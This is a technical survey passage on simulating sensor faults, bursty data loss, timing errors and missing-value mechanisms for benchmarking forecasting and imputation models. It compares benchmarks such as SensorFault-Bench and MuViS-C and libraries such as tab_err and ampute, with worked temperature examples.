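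The gain error in SensorFault-Bench shrinks deviations from the mean, while the one in MuViS-C enlarges them. At s = 0.5, SensorFault-Bench multiplies deviations by 0.625, which changes a reading of 23 °C to 22.06 °C. MuViS-C doubles them, which changes the same reading to 25.5 °C. A model could handle a weakened signal well and an exaggerated one badly, so neither test can replace the other.

Severity also means different things for spikes. In SensorFault-Bench it sets their size. An affected thermometer gets one upward spike, of 5.6 °C at s = 0.5 and 11.25 °C at s = 1. In MuViS-C severity sets how often spikes occur, not how large they can be. At s = 0.5, each reading has a 15% chance of an error between −4.5 and 4.5 °C, so in 23% of draws none of the nine input readings is affected.

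Brandt and colleagues explain their maximum of 3 by the three-sigma rule, a rough convention that treats readings more than three standard deviations from the mean as anomalies. This is easy to interpret for a constant offset, which moves every reading by exactly 3 units at full severity. For noise, 3 is the standard deviation, so about 32% of the added values are larger than 3 in size, compared with about 0.3% under SensorFault-Bench's maximum of 1. A maximum of 3 therefore makes the noise much more extreme than a reader might expect from the rule.

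The clipping faults in MuViS-C can change a few extreme readings even at severity s = 0, where the limits are ±3. At s = 1 both limits are at the mean, so hard clipping makes the whole channel constant. Soft clipping, which MuViS-C includes with α = 0.4, instead multiplies every deviation from the mean by 0.4. This is exactly a gain error, so a fault can become another type as its severity rises.

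### What independent noise leaves out

In SensorFault-Bench, noise is independent from one reading to the next and between channels. MuViS-C's noise formula doesn't link time steps either, although Brandt and colleagues say that real sensor failures are often "subtle, structured, and temporally correlated". An error that is positive now may well be positive an hour later if its cause, such as a weak power supply, persists.

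A first-order autoregressive model adds this kind of memory. Let eₜ be the error at time t:

e₁ = σz₁

eₜ = φeₜ₋₁ + √(1 − φ²) σzₜ for t > 1

x̃ₜ = xₜ + eₜ

The parameter σ is the standard deviation of the error, and φ is the correlation between neighbouring errors, between −1 and 1. Errors h steps apart have a correlation of φʰ. At φ = 0 the model reduces to independent noise. The square root keeps the standard deviation at σ for every value of φ, so a tester can change the correlation without changing the typical size of the errors. Some descriptions omit the square root and give the standard deviation of the new random part instead. With φ = 0.8, the same stated value then produces errors with 1.67 times the standard deviation.

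Memory in the noise matters because averaging reduces independent errors much more than correlated ones. With σ = 0.75 °C, the average of nine errors has a standard deviation of 0.25 °C if they are independent and 0.57 °C if φ = 0.8. The last-value forecaster uses only one reading, so its noise has a standard deviation of 0.75 °C in both cases. A benchmark with independent noise therefore favours models that average over many readings, and may overstate how well they would handle a real fault.

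The value of φ depends on the time between readings. If hourly errors have φ = 0.8, keeping every second reading gives φ = 0.64, so a specification should state the sampling interval. A tester could estimate both parameters by recording a sensor's readings while holding the measured quantity constant.

Channels can also share errors. If cₜ is a random value common to all channels and uₜⱼ is one specific to channel j, all independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

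eₜⱼ = σ[√ρ cₜ + √(1 − ρ) uₜⱼ]

gives any two channels a correlation of ρ. Averaging four thermometers with noise of 0.75 °C reduces it to 0.375 °C if ρ = 0 and to 0.59 °C if ρ = 0.5. If ρ = 1, averaging does not help at all.

Evidence is mixed on how often faults occur together. Windmann and colleagues describe a case from Ni and colleagues in which a low battery affected every thermistor (a type of temperature sensor) on one buoy, but Sharma and colleagues found no correlation in space or time among the faults in their datasets. That finding concerns when and where faults occurred, so it provides little evidence about whether the errors within one fault are correlated. A tester whose sensors share a battery or a data converter should probably still include shared errors.

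### Magnitudes in real sensors

Balaban and colleagues collected fault sizes from earlier publications. They found very few reports of actual sensor faults, so they pooled the sizes across different kinds of sensor, including accelerometers, thermometers and fuel-flow meters. The table applies their percentages to the example thermometer's mean of 20.5 °C and compares the results with the benchmarks at full severity.

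| Fault | Range in the literature (median) | On the thermometer (median) | SensorFault-Bench | MuViS-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 1.2–60% of the nominal value (20%) | 0.25–12.3 °C (4.1 °C) | 1.1 °C | 4.5 °C |
| Drift, at its end | 6–75% of the nominal value (29%) | 1.2–15.4 °C (5.9 °C) | not scored | 4.5 °C |
| Gain below 1 | factor 0.3–0.7 (0.45) | same factors | 0.25 | not included |
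| Gain above 1 | factor 2.5–4.8 (3.28) | same factors | not scored | 3 |

The benchmarks' largest offsets are hard to compare reliably with those in the literature, because a percentage of the nominal value depends on where the temperature scale puts zero. The median bias of 20% is 4.1 °C when calculated in Celsius but 7.7 °C when calculated in Fahrenheit. Using the Celsius figure, MuViS-C's largest offset looks close to the median and SensorFault-Bench's looks mild. Gain factors are easier to compare for accelerometers, whose signals vary around zero, and the two benchmarks cover opposite halves of the range reported for them.

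The collected noise levels range from 2.5% to 250%, with a median of 20%, but the table's wording allows two interpretations. If the percentage is relative to the signal's range, the median is 1 °C on the thermometer. If it is the full spread of the noise relative to the nominal value, the median is 4.1 °C from lowest to highest, which is roughly the spread of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C. Under either interpretation, the median is below SensorFault-Bench's maximum of 1.5 °C and well below MuViS-C's 4.5 °C.

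Balaban and colleagues added faults to recordings from an electromechanical actuator. Their drift rates ran from 0.005 to 0.25 °F per second. Even the slowest, equivalent to 10 °C per hour, is far faster than the several degrees per year they report for resistance thermometers. They presumably chose such fast drift because each faulty segment lasted only 90 seconds, too short for realistic ageing to be visible. They also changed the drift rate at random from one stretch to the next, so their drift was less regular than the straight ramp in either benchmark.

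Sharma and colleagues examined field recordings in which a faulty analogue-to-digital converter made a chlorophyll sensor in a lake report four to five times the true concentration. One reading from a humidity sensor was about three times the others. A spike to three times the usual value would put the example thermometer at 61.5 °C, or 27 standardised units above its mean, far beyond either benchmark. Such multiples don't transfer well between sensors with different zeros, but they suggest that a maximum of 7.5 is not especially extreme for a spike.

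Among the four datasets, the share of faulty readings was below 0.01% in a six-month recording and close to 20% in a three-month one. In one dataset, noise and constant readings together affected 15–35% of the samples, depending on the sensor node. Spikes were rare, at about one every two days in one dataset. These shares are estimates, because the true values were unknown and the detection methods both missed faults and raised false alarms.

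To test those detection methods, Sharma and colleagues injected noise into real recordings. According to Windmann and colleagues, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1.5 or 3 times the local standard deviation, and the faults lasted from under 15 minutes to more than six hours. The factor of 3 can add much less noise here than the same factor does at MuViS-C's maximum, because a local standard deviation can be much smaller than that of a whole series. For example, the sixth to eighth temperature readings are 19, 18 and 19, with a standard deviation of 0.47 °C. Three times that is 1.41 °C, or 0.94 standardised units, close to SensorFault-Bench's maximum of 1.

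## Data loss, frozen readings and timing faults

Sensors and networks can also lose readings, repeat old ones or attach readings to the wrong times. In the simplest model of loss, each reading is lost with probability q, independently of the others. *METTLE* (2026), which presents a code for recovering lost network packets, calls this kind of loss "memoryless". The model also assumes that loss doesn't depend on the reading's value.

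### Independent and bursty loss

Under independent loss, a burst (an unbroken run of missing readings) has length k with probability (1 − q)qᵏ⁻¹, and its mean length is 1/(1 − q). At q = 0.1 the mean is 1.11 readings, so most losses are isolated.

Edgar Gilbert published a model of bursty errors in 1960. In its simplest form, the channel is in either a good state, where every reading arrives, or a loss state, where none does. Before each new reading, the channel moves from good to loss with probability p and from loss to good with probability r. In the long run it must enter the loss state as often as it leaves, so (1 − L)p = Lr, where L is the loss rate. This gives

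L = p/(p + r) and B = 1/r

where B is the mean burst length. To get a chosen loss rate and burst length, a tester sets r = 1/B and p = Lr/(1 − L). For 10% loss in bursts of five readings on average, r = 0.2 and p = 0.022. Independent loss is the special case in which p + r = 1.

The two models can have the same loss rate and still do very different things to the nine inputs of the temperature example:

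| | Independent, q = 0.1 | Bursty, p = 0.022, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Mean burst length | 1.11 | 5 |
| Chance of losing at least one of the nine inputs | 61% | 25% |
| Mean number missing when any are missing | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Chance of losing all of the last three inputs | 0.1% | 6.4% |

The fault specification must therefore include the burst length and the channel's starting state as well as the loss rate. The bursty column assumes that the channel starts in the loss state 10% of the time. If the software always starts the channel in the good state and delivers the first reading, only 5.5% of the nine readings go missing on average, because the channel has too little time to reach its long-run behaviour.

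Bursts also weaken some common defences, such as sending every message twice. Bansal and Gangwani (2026) tested this defence on simulated robots in *AgentComm-Bench*. With 80% independent loss, both copies are lost 64% of the time, and the robots reached 21.9% of their waypoints, compared with 10.0% when they sent each message once. Under the 10% settings in the table, both copies would be lost 1% of the time with independent loss, but 8% of the time if they were sent one after the other through the bursty channel. Bansal and Gangwani report that sending messages twice still helped when losses were bursty.

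### The Elliott extension

E. O. Elliott extended the model in 1963 by giving each state its own loss probability. If the good state loses a share g of readings and the bad state a share b, the loss rate is

L = (rg + pb)/(p + r)

Some descriptions instead give the probability of no error in each state. *Towards Loss-Resilient Image Coding for Unstable Satellite Networks* (2025), for example, uses k and h for these probabilities, so g = 1 − k and b = 1 − h.

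A Gilbert-Elliott model can produce shorter bursts than independent loss. *Every Packet Counts* (2026) presents its test of image compression as one of bursty loss, with p = 0.417, r = 0.973, g = 0.052 and b = 0.380. The formula gives a loss rate of 15.0%, matching the paper's figure of about 15%. But the channel leaves the bad state almost at once. If it can change state before each packet, the chance of losing a packet straight after another loss is 9.2%, lower than the average, and the mean burst is 1.10 packets, compared with 1.18 for independent loss at the same rate.

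The time step also affects how losses cluster. *AutoRec* (2025), a study of live video streaming, lets the state change every 30 milliseconds, with p = 0.2 and r = 0.8. Because these add up to 1, each interval's state is independent of the one before, and losses cluster only because packets sent within the same 30 milliseconds share a state. If the same probabilities were applied to each packet, losses would not cluster beyond chance. Packet size has a similar effect on sensor data. If a thermometer sends five readings per packet, even independent packet loss removes readings in blocks of five.

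### Settings that produce the wrong loss

Settings that look correct can also produce the wrong loss rate if software misapplies them. In *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, Bouazizi (2026) examined a testbed used by 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards. Two of its network profiles were meant to lose 1% and 3% of packets in bursts. The software used these loss rates as p, and separate "correlation" settings of 35% and 40% as r. This produces loss rates of 2.78% and 6.98%, more than twice the intended ones. To get the intended rates with the same burst lengths, p would have to be 0.35% and 1.24%.

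Other profiles used a simpler correlated-loss option in netem, the standard Linux tool for imitating a poor network. This option mixes each random number with the previous one, which pulls the results towards the middle of their range. When the loss rate is set low, the extreme values that trigger a loss then occur too rarely. In ten million runs at a nominal loss of 0.1%, Bouazizi found no losses with a correlation of 25% and 10,074 with a correlation of zero. Testers who use such tools should publish the measured loss rate and burst lengths as well as the settings.

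### What the model receives after a loss

Most models need a number in every position, so something has to fill the gap. Suppose the fourth, fifth and sixth temperature readings (22, 20 and 19) go missing. The common filling rules give the averaging forecaster quite different inputs:

| Filling rule | Readings 4 to 6 (°C) | Averaging forecast (°C) | Error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 22, 20, 19 | 20.33 | 1.67 |
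| Repeat the last value | 23, 23, 23 | 21.22 | 0.78 |
| Zero, before standardising | 0, 0, 0 | 13.56 | 8.44 |
| Zero, after standardising | 20.5, 20.5, 20.5 | 20.39 | 1.61 |
| Linear interpolation | 21.75, 20.5, 19.25 | 20.39 | 1.61 |
| Flag the gap and skip it | none | 20.33 | 1.67 |

Repeating the last value, also called forward filling, more than halves the error here, but only because the gap happens to follow the warmest reading and the target is also warm. A zero inserted before standardising represents a freezing room, but if inserted afterwards it represents a room at the average temperature.

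This gap does not affect the last-value forecaster under any of the rules. If the last three inputs are missing instead, forward filling gives it 19 °C and its error rises from 1 to 3 °C. Interpolation is impossible without a later reading. A tester who interpolates over the whole series would use the target, 22 °C, as the far end of the gap. The ninth reading would then become 21.25 °C, and the forecaster's error would fall to 0.75 °C because information about the target had leaked into its input.

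How well interpolation works depends largely on the length of the gap. In *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025), it remained highly competitive with large pretrained models when 50–70% of readings were missing individually, but it got much worse when whole days were missing. In the physiological recordings studied in *The Stationarity Bias* (2026), linear interpolation beat deep-learning models in stable stretches at every gap length from 10 to 60 minutes. A straight line cannot restore a peak that rises and falls inside the gap, and in stretches with peaks, such as those after meals, linear interpolation was better on average only for gaps of one to two hours.

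Flagging missing values lets the model distinguish filled-in values from real ones. The forecasting model in *t₀* (2026), for instance, receives a zero in each empty position and a mask that marks the position as missing. But the pipeline can only flag gaps it detects, and a frozen sensor is harder to detect because it keeps sending plausible numbers.

### Frozen readings and gaps in SensorFault-Bench

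The benchmark of Windmann and colleagues includes two faults of this kind. StuckSensor freezes some of the continuous channels, each over its own stretch of time, while MissingData removes the same stretch from every channel and forward-fills it. For an input of n readings, the affected stretch has length

ℓ = ⌈θ(s)(n − 1)⌉

where θ(s) rises from 0 to 1 for StuckSensor and from 0 to 0.5 for MissingData. With 96 hourly readings, the maximum is 95 for StuckSensor and 48 for MissingData. If the stretch starts at position a, both faults apply the same formula to each affected channel j:

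x̃ᵢⱼ = xₐ₋₁,ⱼ for i = a, …, a + ℓ − 1

StuckSensor and MissingData both repeat the last reading before the faulty stretch, so the model receives a constant segment either way. In the temperature example, n = 9, and the change from 22, 20, 19 to 23, 23, 23 could be a StuckSensor fault at s = 0.375 or a MissingData fault at s = 0.75. With several channels, a model might tell the two faults apart from whether all the channels went flat at once. Windmann and colleagues point out that the benchmark supplies no missing-value flag, so it doesn't test models that can use one.

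The placement rule makes the test milder for some forecasters. The start a is equally likely to be any position from 2 to n − ℓ + 1, so a MissingData gap of 48 readings has 48 possible starts, and only one of them makes it reach the final reading. The gap therefore almost never affects the last-value forecaster. In a live system, an outage still under way when the forecast is due may well be the most important case, and a tester interested in it should fix the gap at the end of the input.

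The damage these faults do also depends on the forecasting task. On the electricity-transformer data, one of the two was the most damaging fault for all seven models when they forecast every channel 96 hours ahead, with degradations from 1.06 to 1.45. When the same kinds of model forecast only the oil temperature, faults in recorded values were the most damaging for all seven.

The benchmark's training faults include a burst model called PacketLoss. As severity s rises from 0 to 1, the chance of starting a burst rises from 0 to 0.25 and the chance of continuing one rises from 0 to 0.9. Apart from one start that the benchmark always includes, this looks like the Gilbert model with a start probability of p = 0.25s and an end probability of r = 1 − 0.9s. The long-run loss rate would be 19% at s = 0.5 and 71% at s = 1, and the mean burst would grow from 1.8 readings to 10. A severity of 0.5 would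 therefore cause only about a quarter of the maximum loss.

### Timing faults

A sensor's clock can run too fast or too slow, and a recording system can attach late readings to the wrong times. SensorFault-Bench imitates such errors by changing the speed at which a channel plays back its own history. The fault affects half of the input, or 48 of 96 readings. Starting at position a, the i-th affected reading becomes

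x̃ₐ₊ᵢ₋₁ = x(a − 1 + i/ρ)

where x(·) interpolates linearly between neighbouring readings, and any position past the end of the input gives the final reading. TimeStretch raises ρ from 1 to 5 as severity grows, which slows the signal down. TimeCompress lowers ρ from 1 to 0.1, which speeds it up.

Windmann and colleagues illustrate the rule with the readings 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. At ρ = 2, the playback moves in half steps and produces 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. In the benchmark, the fault would cover only three of the five readings. If it started at the second, the model would receive 10, 15, 20, 25 and 50, with a jump where the clean data resume. With ρ = 0.5 over the same three readings, the playback skips every other reading and then runs out of readings, giving 10, 30, 50, 50 and 50.

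TimeCompress is therefore partly another frozen-reading fault. At full severity it advances ten readings at a time, so at most nine of the 48 affected positions hold readings from before the end of the input. The other 39 or more repeat the final reading. A model that handles TimeCompress badly may have trouble with flat segments rather than with fast signals.

At full strength, TimeStretch makes readings out of date instead. If it affects the last 48 hours, the final value was actually recorded about 38 hours earlier, so the last-value forecaster uses old data with no sign of a gap.

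Network tests can also reorder data by accident. When netem gives each packet its own random delay, a later packet can overtake an earlier one. Bouazizi cites measurements by the company ATEME in which 65.7% of packets arrived out of order on a profile with a 30-millisecond delay and a jitter setting of 10. A specification that states only the delay and its variation leaves out whether packets must stay in order.

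### Burst lengths in real systems

The little published evidence on burst lengths suggests that a single average can be misleading. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026), a study of remote surgery, describes severe loss in wireless networks as often bursty. It uses a four-state Gilbert-Elliott model, citing earlier work that validated this version for Wi-Fi and LTE mobile networks. It also replaces the Gilbert model's burst lengths with a Lomax distribution, which produces very long bursts more often. If bursts average five readings, the Gilbert model produces one longer than 50 readings about once in 70,000 bursts, while a Lomax distribution with the same mean and a shape parameter of 2 does so about once in 120.

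The sensor archives behind SensorFault-Bench have long gaps too. In the stretches that Windmann and colleagues kept, gaps last up to 24 hours in the Beijing air-pollution target and up to 13 hours and 20 minutes in the wind turbine's power reading. These maxima partly reflect the selection, because the researchers split the recordings wherever the target was missing for more than a day. Every turbine channel they dropped for long gaps had a gap of more than 35 days, far longer than the benchmark's 96-hour input. They forward-filled the shorter gaps, so even the clean data contain some frozen stretches.

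*T1* (2026) covers both isolated losses and outages by combining a 5% chance of losing single readings with a 0.15% chance of losing blocks of 24 to 96 readings. If 0.15% is the probability that a block starts at any given reading, about 13% of the data go missing, but if it is the share of the data lost in blocks, the total is only about 5%. The paper's wording suggests the first meaning, but it does not state the total loss rate, which would have settled the question.

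### Scattered and bursty loss in learned models

It seems natural to expect long gaps to do more harm than scattered ones, and the researchers behind *t₀* expected this too. They removed the same number of readings from the inputs of three pretrained forecasting models, either at random points or in contiguous blocks, on 12 forecasting tasks. The table shows the error of the models' probabilistic forecasts relative to clean data:

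| Model | 10% missing, scattered | 10% missing, blocks | 50% missing, scattered | 50% missing, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| TiRex | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.32 | 1.17 |

Scattered loss was worse than block loss for every model at every rate tested, from 10% to 75%. *t₀* attributes this to the models reading a series in patches, which are groups of consecutive readings. Block loss leaves most patches complete, while scattered loss damages nearly all of them. With patches of 32 readings, as in t0-alpha, independent loss of 10% of readings leaves about 3% of patches intact. Chronos-2 probably did best partly because it forecasts related series together and can use one to make up for gaps in another.

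When the task is to fill gaps, blocks of missing readings are usually harder than scattered ones. *Zeus* (2026) tested nine models on the electricity-transformer data with 12.5% of readings missing, either at random or in blocks averaging eight readings. Eight of the nine had larger errors on blocks. The squared error of DLinear, a simple linear model, was 0.111 with random gaps and 0.215 with blocks. The exception was UniTS, whose error fell from 0.672 to 0.628. In the middle of a block, a model lacks the neighbouring readings it would usually have when filling a single missing reading.

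Training can reverse this pattern. On three other datasets, the average squared error of MOMENT, a pretrained model, was 0.143 when whole patches were missing and 0.175 when the same share of single readings was missing. *Zeus* attributes this to pretraining on patch-sized gaps. Training on one shape of gap can apparently make a model better at handling that shape, so a benchmark that uses the same shape will overstate the model's robustness to other gaps.

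Results for images and video are less informative about bursts. *ScalablePromptus* (2026) compared two video systems based on generative models at average loss rates of 5–20%, under channels that ranged from isolated losses to long bursts. The new system beat the older one, Promptus, in every case with loss, so this ranking didn't depend on the burst pattern. *Every Packet Counts* tested its image codec under Gilbert-Elliott loss, but the losses were slightly less clustered than independent ones. The codec, trained only on uniform loss, gave more consistent results than a rival trained on a Gilbert-Elliott channel, but this doesn't show that training on uniform loss prepares a codec for bursts.

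Some tests have covered only independent loss. In one of them, the 3GPP study, two models answered 125 questions about video sent as small numbered tokens. At loss rates up to 10%, neither model's score changed by more than three correct answers. At 20%, one model's score fell from 63 correct answers to 54 and the other's from 58 to 52. Bouazizi warns against applying these results to correlated loss. A burst could remove every packet for the few seconds of video needed to answer a question, even at a loss rate that seems harmless when the losses are spread out.

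## Missing-value patterns in tables

In tables of survey answers, medical tests or machine logs, whether a value is missing often depends on the value itself. People with high incomes may skip the question about income, and a thermometer may switch off when it overheats. In the loss models for sensor and network data, by contrast, a reading's value has no effect on whether it gets lost.

### Rubin's three mechanisms

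In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin defined conditions under which an analyst can safely ignore why data are missing. Statisticians sort missing data into three classes, called mechanisms, as Jung, Chandler and colleagues explain in *MechDetect* (2025). Let X be the complete table and M its mask, with a 1 for each missing entry. X_obs denotes the observed entries of X, and X_mis denotes the missing ones.

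- missing completely at random (MCAR): P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M), so the gaps don't depend on the data
- missing at random (MAR): P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M | X_obs), so the gaps depend only on visible values
- missing not at random (MNAR): P(M | X_obs, X_mis) still depends on X_mis when X_obs is known

"Missing at random" (MAR) is a confusing name, since the gaps do depend on the data. Jung and colleagues use the example of a table of heroes and the number of quests each has completed. The counts are MAR if they are missing for heroes whose names begin with P, and missing not at random (MNAR) if they are missing whenever they exceed 5.

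Now suppose three of the ten temperature readings are missing, a rate of 30%. A second column, with no gaps, records whether the sun was shining. The sun shone during the second, third, fourth, ninth and tenth readings, which average 21.8 °C. The other five average 19.2 °C.

| Mechanism | Missing readings | Mean of the other seven (°C) | Mean corrected for sunshine (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | any three | 20.5 on average | 20.5 on average |
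| MAR | any three of the five sunny ones | 19.9 on average | 20.5 on average |
| MNAR | the three highest (23, 22 and 22) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The correction averages the sunny and cloudy readings separately and gives each group its true weight of one half. It removes the error caused by MAR but only half of the error caused by MNAR, because the missing sunny readings were warmer than the visible ones. Under MNAR, the standard deviation of the visible readings also drops from 1.5 to 1.03 °C, so a tester who scaled noise by it would add about a third less than intended.

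MAR requires that the values used to decide which entries to remove remain observed. If the sunshine column had gaps in the same rows as the temperature column, the mechanism would be MNAR, even though the rule for removing temperatures had not changed.

One small mask is not enough to identify the mechanism. The readings 23, 22 and 22 always go missing under the MNAR rule in the table, but also in one MAR draw out of 10 and one MCAR draw out of 120. Larger tables contain more evidence. Jung and colleagues built an algorithm, MechDetect, that trains three classifiers. The first predicts the mask from the whole table, the second predicts a shuffled copy of the mask, and the third predicts the real mask without using the affected column. If the first classifier does no better than the second, MechDetect reports MCAR. Otherwise, it reports MNAR if leaving out the affected column makes the predictions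 worse, and MAR if it doesn't.

Given the clean values as input, MechDetect identified the mechanism with a mean accuracy of 89% across 101 datasets, with error rates from 10% to 90%. When it was given the perturbed tables instead, the missing-value markers revealed the mask, and the median accuracy for MCAR fell to about zero. People who receive only a perturbed table will therefore struggle to identify the mechanism, so whoever injects the fault should state it.

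### A logistic model of missingness

Removing exactly the highest values is an extreme rule. A logistic model covers the range between that and random removal. Let zᵢ be the i-th reading in standardised units. The chance that it goes missing is

P(Mᵢ = 1) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bzᵢ))

The slope b sets how strongly the chance depends on the reading. Each additional standardised unit multiplies the odds of going missing by e^b, which is about 2.7 for b = 1 and 20 for b = 3. A negative slope makes low readings more likely to go missing. The intercept a sets the overall rate q. If b is 0, the mechanism is MCAR and a = ln(q/(1 − q)), or −0.85 for a rate of 30%. For any other slope, the tester has to find the value of a at which the average chance over all n rows equals q:

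(1/n) Σ 1/(1 + e^−(a + bzᵢ)) = q

This equation usually has no simple solution, but the average rises steadily with a, so a computer can narrow down the answer by trial. The table below shows the results for the ten temperature readings at a rate of 30%. The last column weights each reading by its chance of remaining.

| Slope b | Intercept a | Chance of losing 18 °C | Chance of losing 23 °C | Mean of what remains (°C) |
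|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.85 | 30% | 30% | 20.5 |
| 1 | −1.03 | 6% | 65% | 20.1 |
| 3 | −2.07 | 0.1% | 95% | 19.8 |
| very large | −0.67b | 0% | 100% | 19.7 |

A tester who changes the slope must also change the intercept to keep the missing rate at 30%. With b = 3 and the intercept still at −0.85, the rate would be 42%, and the tester might attribute damage from the higher rate to the mechanism.

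The model is MNAR when z is the temperature itself, and MAR when z comes from a column that is always visible, such as sunshine. The model can't describe a sensor that fails in both heat and cold, because the chance of a missing value either only rises or only falls with z. Replacing z with its absolute value solves this.

The specification should also state which data the tester used to set the intercept. With b = 1 and a = −1.03, the model removes on average 38% of the first five temperature readings, which are warmer, and 22% of the last five. The 30% is an average, as with any mask that treats each reading independently.

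### Patterns across columns

When a table has several columns, the specification must also state which of them lose values together. Suppose a table has 100 rows and four columns, and 40 of its 400 cells are missing. Many analysts delete every incomplete row before training a model. They would have 90 rows left if the missing cells made up 10 entire rows, but only 60 if each missing cell were in a different row.

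| Pattern | Parameters | Complete rows left |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | the rate in each column | about 66 |
| Single column | the column and the number of rows | 60 |
| Block | the set of columns, the number of rows and whether the rows are adjacent | 80, for a block of two columns |
| Monotone | the order of the columns and the dropout rate before each | 79, if the last three columns lack 6, 13 and 21 values |

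Each pattern also needs a mechanism that selects the affected rows. A block can occur when a device that measures two quantities fails. If the rows are successive readings, the block also has a duration, and the burst models for sensor data apply. In a monotone pattern, a row with a gap in one column also has gaps in all later columns. This happens in medical studies when participants leave and don't come back.

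Testers who want gaps in many columns also need to decide which columns may influence which others. *MIRRAMS* (2025) splits the columns into two groups. Values in the first group go missing completely at random, and those still visible determine the chance of a gap in the second group, which makes the gaps there MAR. For MNAR, the hidden values in the first group also affect that chance. *CACTI* (2025) starts from a MAR mechanism and makes it MNAR by randomly hiding values in the columns that drive it. The MNAR table will therefore have more missing cells than the MAR table unless the tester lowers the missing rate elsewhere.

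In both designs, an MNAR gap can depend on a different column, whereas in the temperature example it depends on the missing value itself. The label "MNAR" covers both cases, so a specification needs to state the actual rule.

### tab_err

calgo-lab's *tab_err* is a Python package for injecting errors into tables. It separates three choices: the error mechanism selects the wrong cells, the error type determines how their values change, and the error rate sets how many there are. The underlying paper is *Towards Realistic Error Models for Tabular Data* (Jung, Jäger and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments test both data-cleaning algorithms and prediction models on tables damaged in this way.

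The tab_err package extends Rubin's classes from missing values to any error. As *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) summarises them, errors completely at random (ECAR) are independent of the data, errors at random (EAR) depend on another column, and errors not at random (ENAR) depend on the same column. The package's documentation is less clear. Its entry for EAR repeats the definition of ECAR, and its entry for ENAR also allows errors to depend on other columns.

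Separating the mechanism from the type lets a tester apply different errors to the same cells. Suppose the mask marks the three highest temperature readings. If the type replaces them with missing values, the mean of the remaining readings is 19.7 °C. If the type subtracts 4.5 °C, the three readings become 18.5, 17.5 and 17.5 °C, and the column's mean is 19.15 °C. A wrong-unit error that converts them to Fahrenheit gives 73.4, 71.6 and 71.6, and the column's mean becomes 35.5. tab_err also has types for text, such as typing errors and swapped categories.

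To damage one column, the user of tab_err must supply:

- the table and the column
- an error mechanism
- an error type, with any settings it needs, such as the amount to add
- an error rate between 0 and 1

tab_err returns a damaged copy of the table and the mask. The rate sets the exact number of errors, so a rate of 0.1 in a column of 100 values produces ten errors. When a test damages several columns, tab_err can save the list of error models for each column as a dictionary, which the tester could publish with the results.

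Setting the seed is optional, as is choosing the column that an error depends on. In a logistic model, the slope controls the strength and direction of this dependence, but the documented interface has no setting for either. "ENAR at 30%" could therefore describe the loss of the three highest temperature readings, which leaves a mean of 19.7 °C, or of the three lowest, which leaves a mean of 21.3 °C. To reproduce the fault, a second tester would need either the mask or the package version and the seeds.

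Default settings are also parameters. Unless the user changes them, the typing-error type assumes an American keyboard and damages every tenth word, with at least one error in each affected cell. A tester can avoid choosing such rules by having a language model write the errors, as in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025).

### Jenga, ampute and PyGrinder

Jenga, a library by Schelter and colleagues, takes much the same inputs as tab_err, namely a column, a fraction of rows, an error type and one of the three mechanisms. It also runs the experiment, repeatedly corrupting the test data and recording the model's score. One option removes values according to how uncertain the model's predictions are for each row. The mask then depends on the model, so two models being compared would receive differently corrupted data unless the tester used the same mask for both.

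The ampute function in the R package mice gives the user more control over the dependence. The user lists which columns may go missing together and how often each such pattern should occur. For every pattern, ampute computes a weighted sum of the columns in each row and converts it into a chance of going missing. By default, it does this with a logistic curve that it shifts to reach the requested rate. The result is MAR if only visible columns have weights, and MNAR if the columns that go missing have weights too. The user can also choose whether high, low, middle or extreme sums are most likely to produce gaps.

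Two of ampute's conventions can cause mistakes. In its pattern table, 0 marks a missing entry and 1 a visible one, the reverse of the masks in tab_err. By default, its rate is the share of rows with missing values, not the share of cells that are missing. If 30% of rows each lack one of four values, 7.5% of the cells are missing.

PyGrinder, a Python package for time series, has separate functions for the three mechanisms and others that remove runs of readings or whole blocks. Its logistic MAR function takes the share of columns that must stay complete and the missing rate for the rest. One of its MNAR functions takes no missing rate and removes every value more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the series' mean. For the temperature series, a setting of 0.5 puts the limit at 21.25 °C and removes the three highest readings, while a setting of 0 removes five. The same setting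 can produce different missing rates in different series, so the tester has to measure the rate afterwards.

### Results at equal missing rates

Schelter and colleagues tested a model that predicts from census-style data whether a person has a high income. They removed 1%, 10%, 50% or 99% of the values in one column at a time, using each of the three mechanisms, and filled the gaps in three ways. The choice of column mattered most. Removing values for the type of employer had almost no effect, while removing marital status reduced performance the most. The mechanism mattered in some cases, including marital status, where the model performed better with MNAR gaps than with the other two kinds, so MNAR is not always the hardest test.

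More recently, Chandler and colleagues injected errors under each mechanism, cleaned the data with the same algorithm and measured how much the cleaning improved a prediction model. The algorithm found about 65% of the errors under every mechanism, but the median improvement was 3.5% for EAR, 2.9% for ENAR and 0.7% for ECAR. Errors that depend on the data may do more harm to begin with, or the algorithm may repair them better. Either way, testing only with purely random errors (ECAR) would have made the cleaning look much less useful.

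There is more evidence on imputation, or filling gaps with estimated values. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) introduced MissBench, a benchmark with 42 small tables and 11 missingness mechanisms. It also compared several versions of one imputation model, each trained on a different mechanism. For three of the missing-not-at-random (MNAR) mechanisms, the version trained on that mechanism had the lowest error, so the ranking of versions changed with the mechanism tested. For two other MNAR mechanisms, the version trained on that mechanism was not among the best two.

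*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) used the same benchmark at a nominal missing rate of 40%. A method that fills gaps from similar rows had errors of 1.075 and 1.039 under two of the MAR mechanisms. Under censoring, which typically hides values beyond a limit, every method had an error above 3. Some of this difference might come from the actual missing rate, since the more structured mechanisms don't always remove exactly 40% of the cells. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* classes nine of the 11 mechanisms as MNAR, while the later paper classes seven that way.

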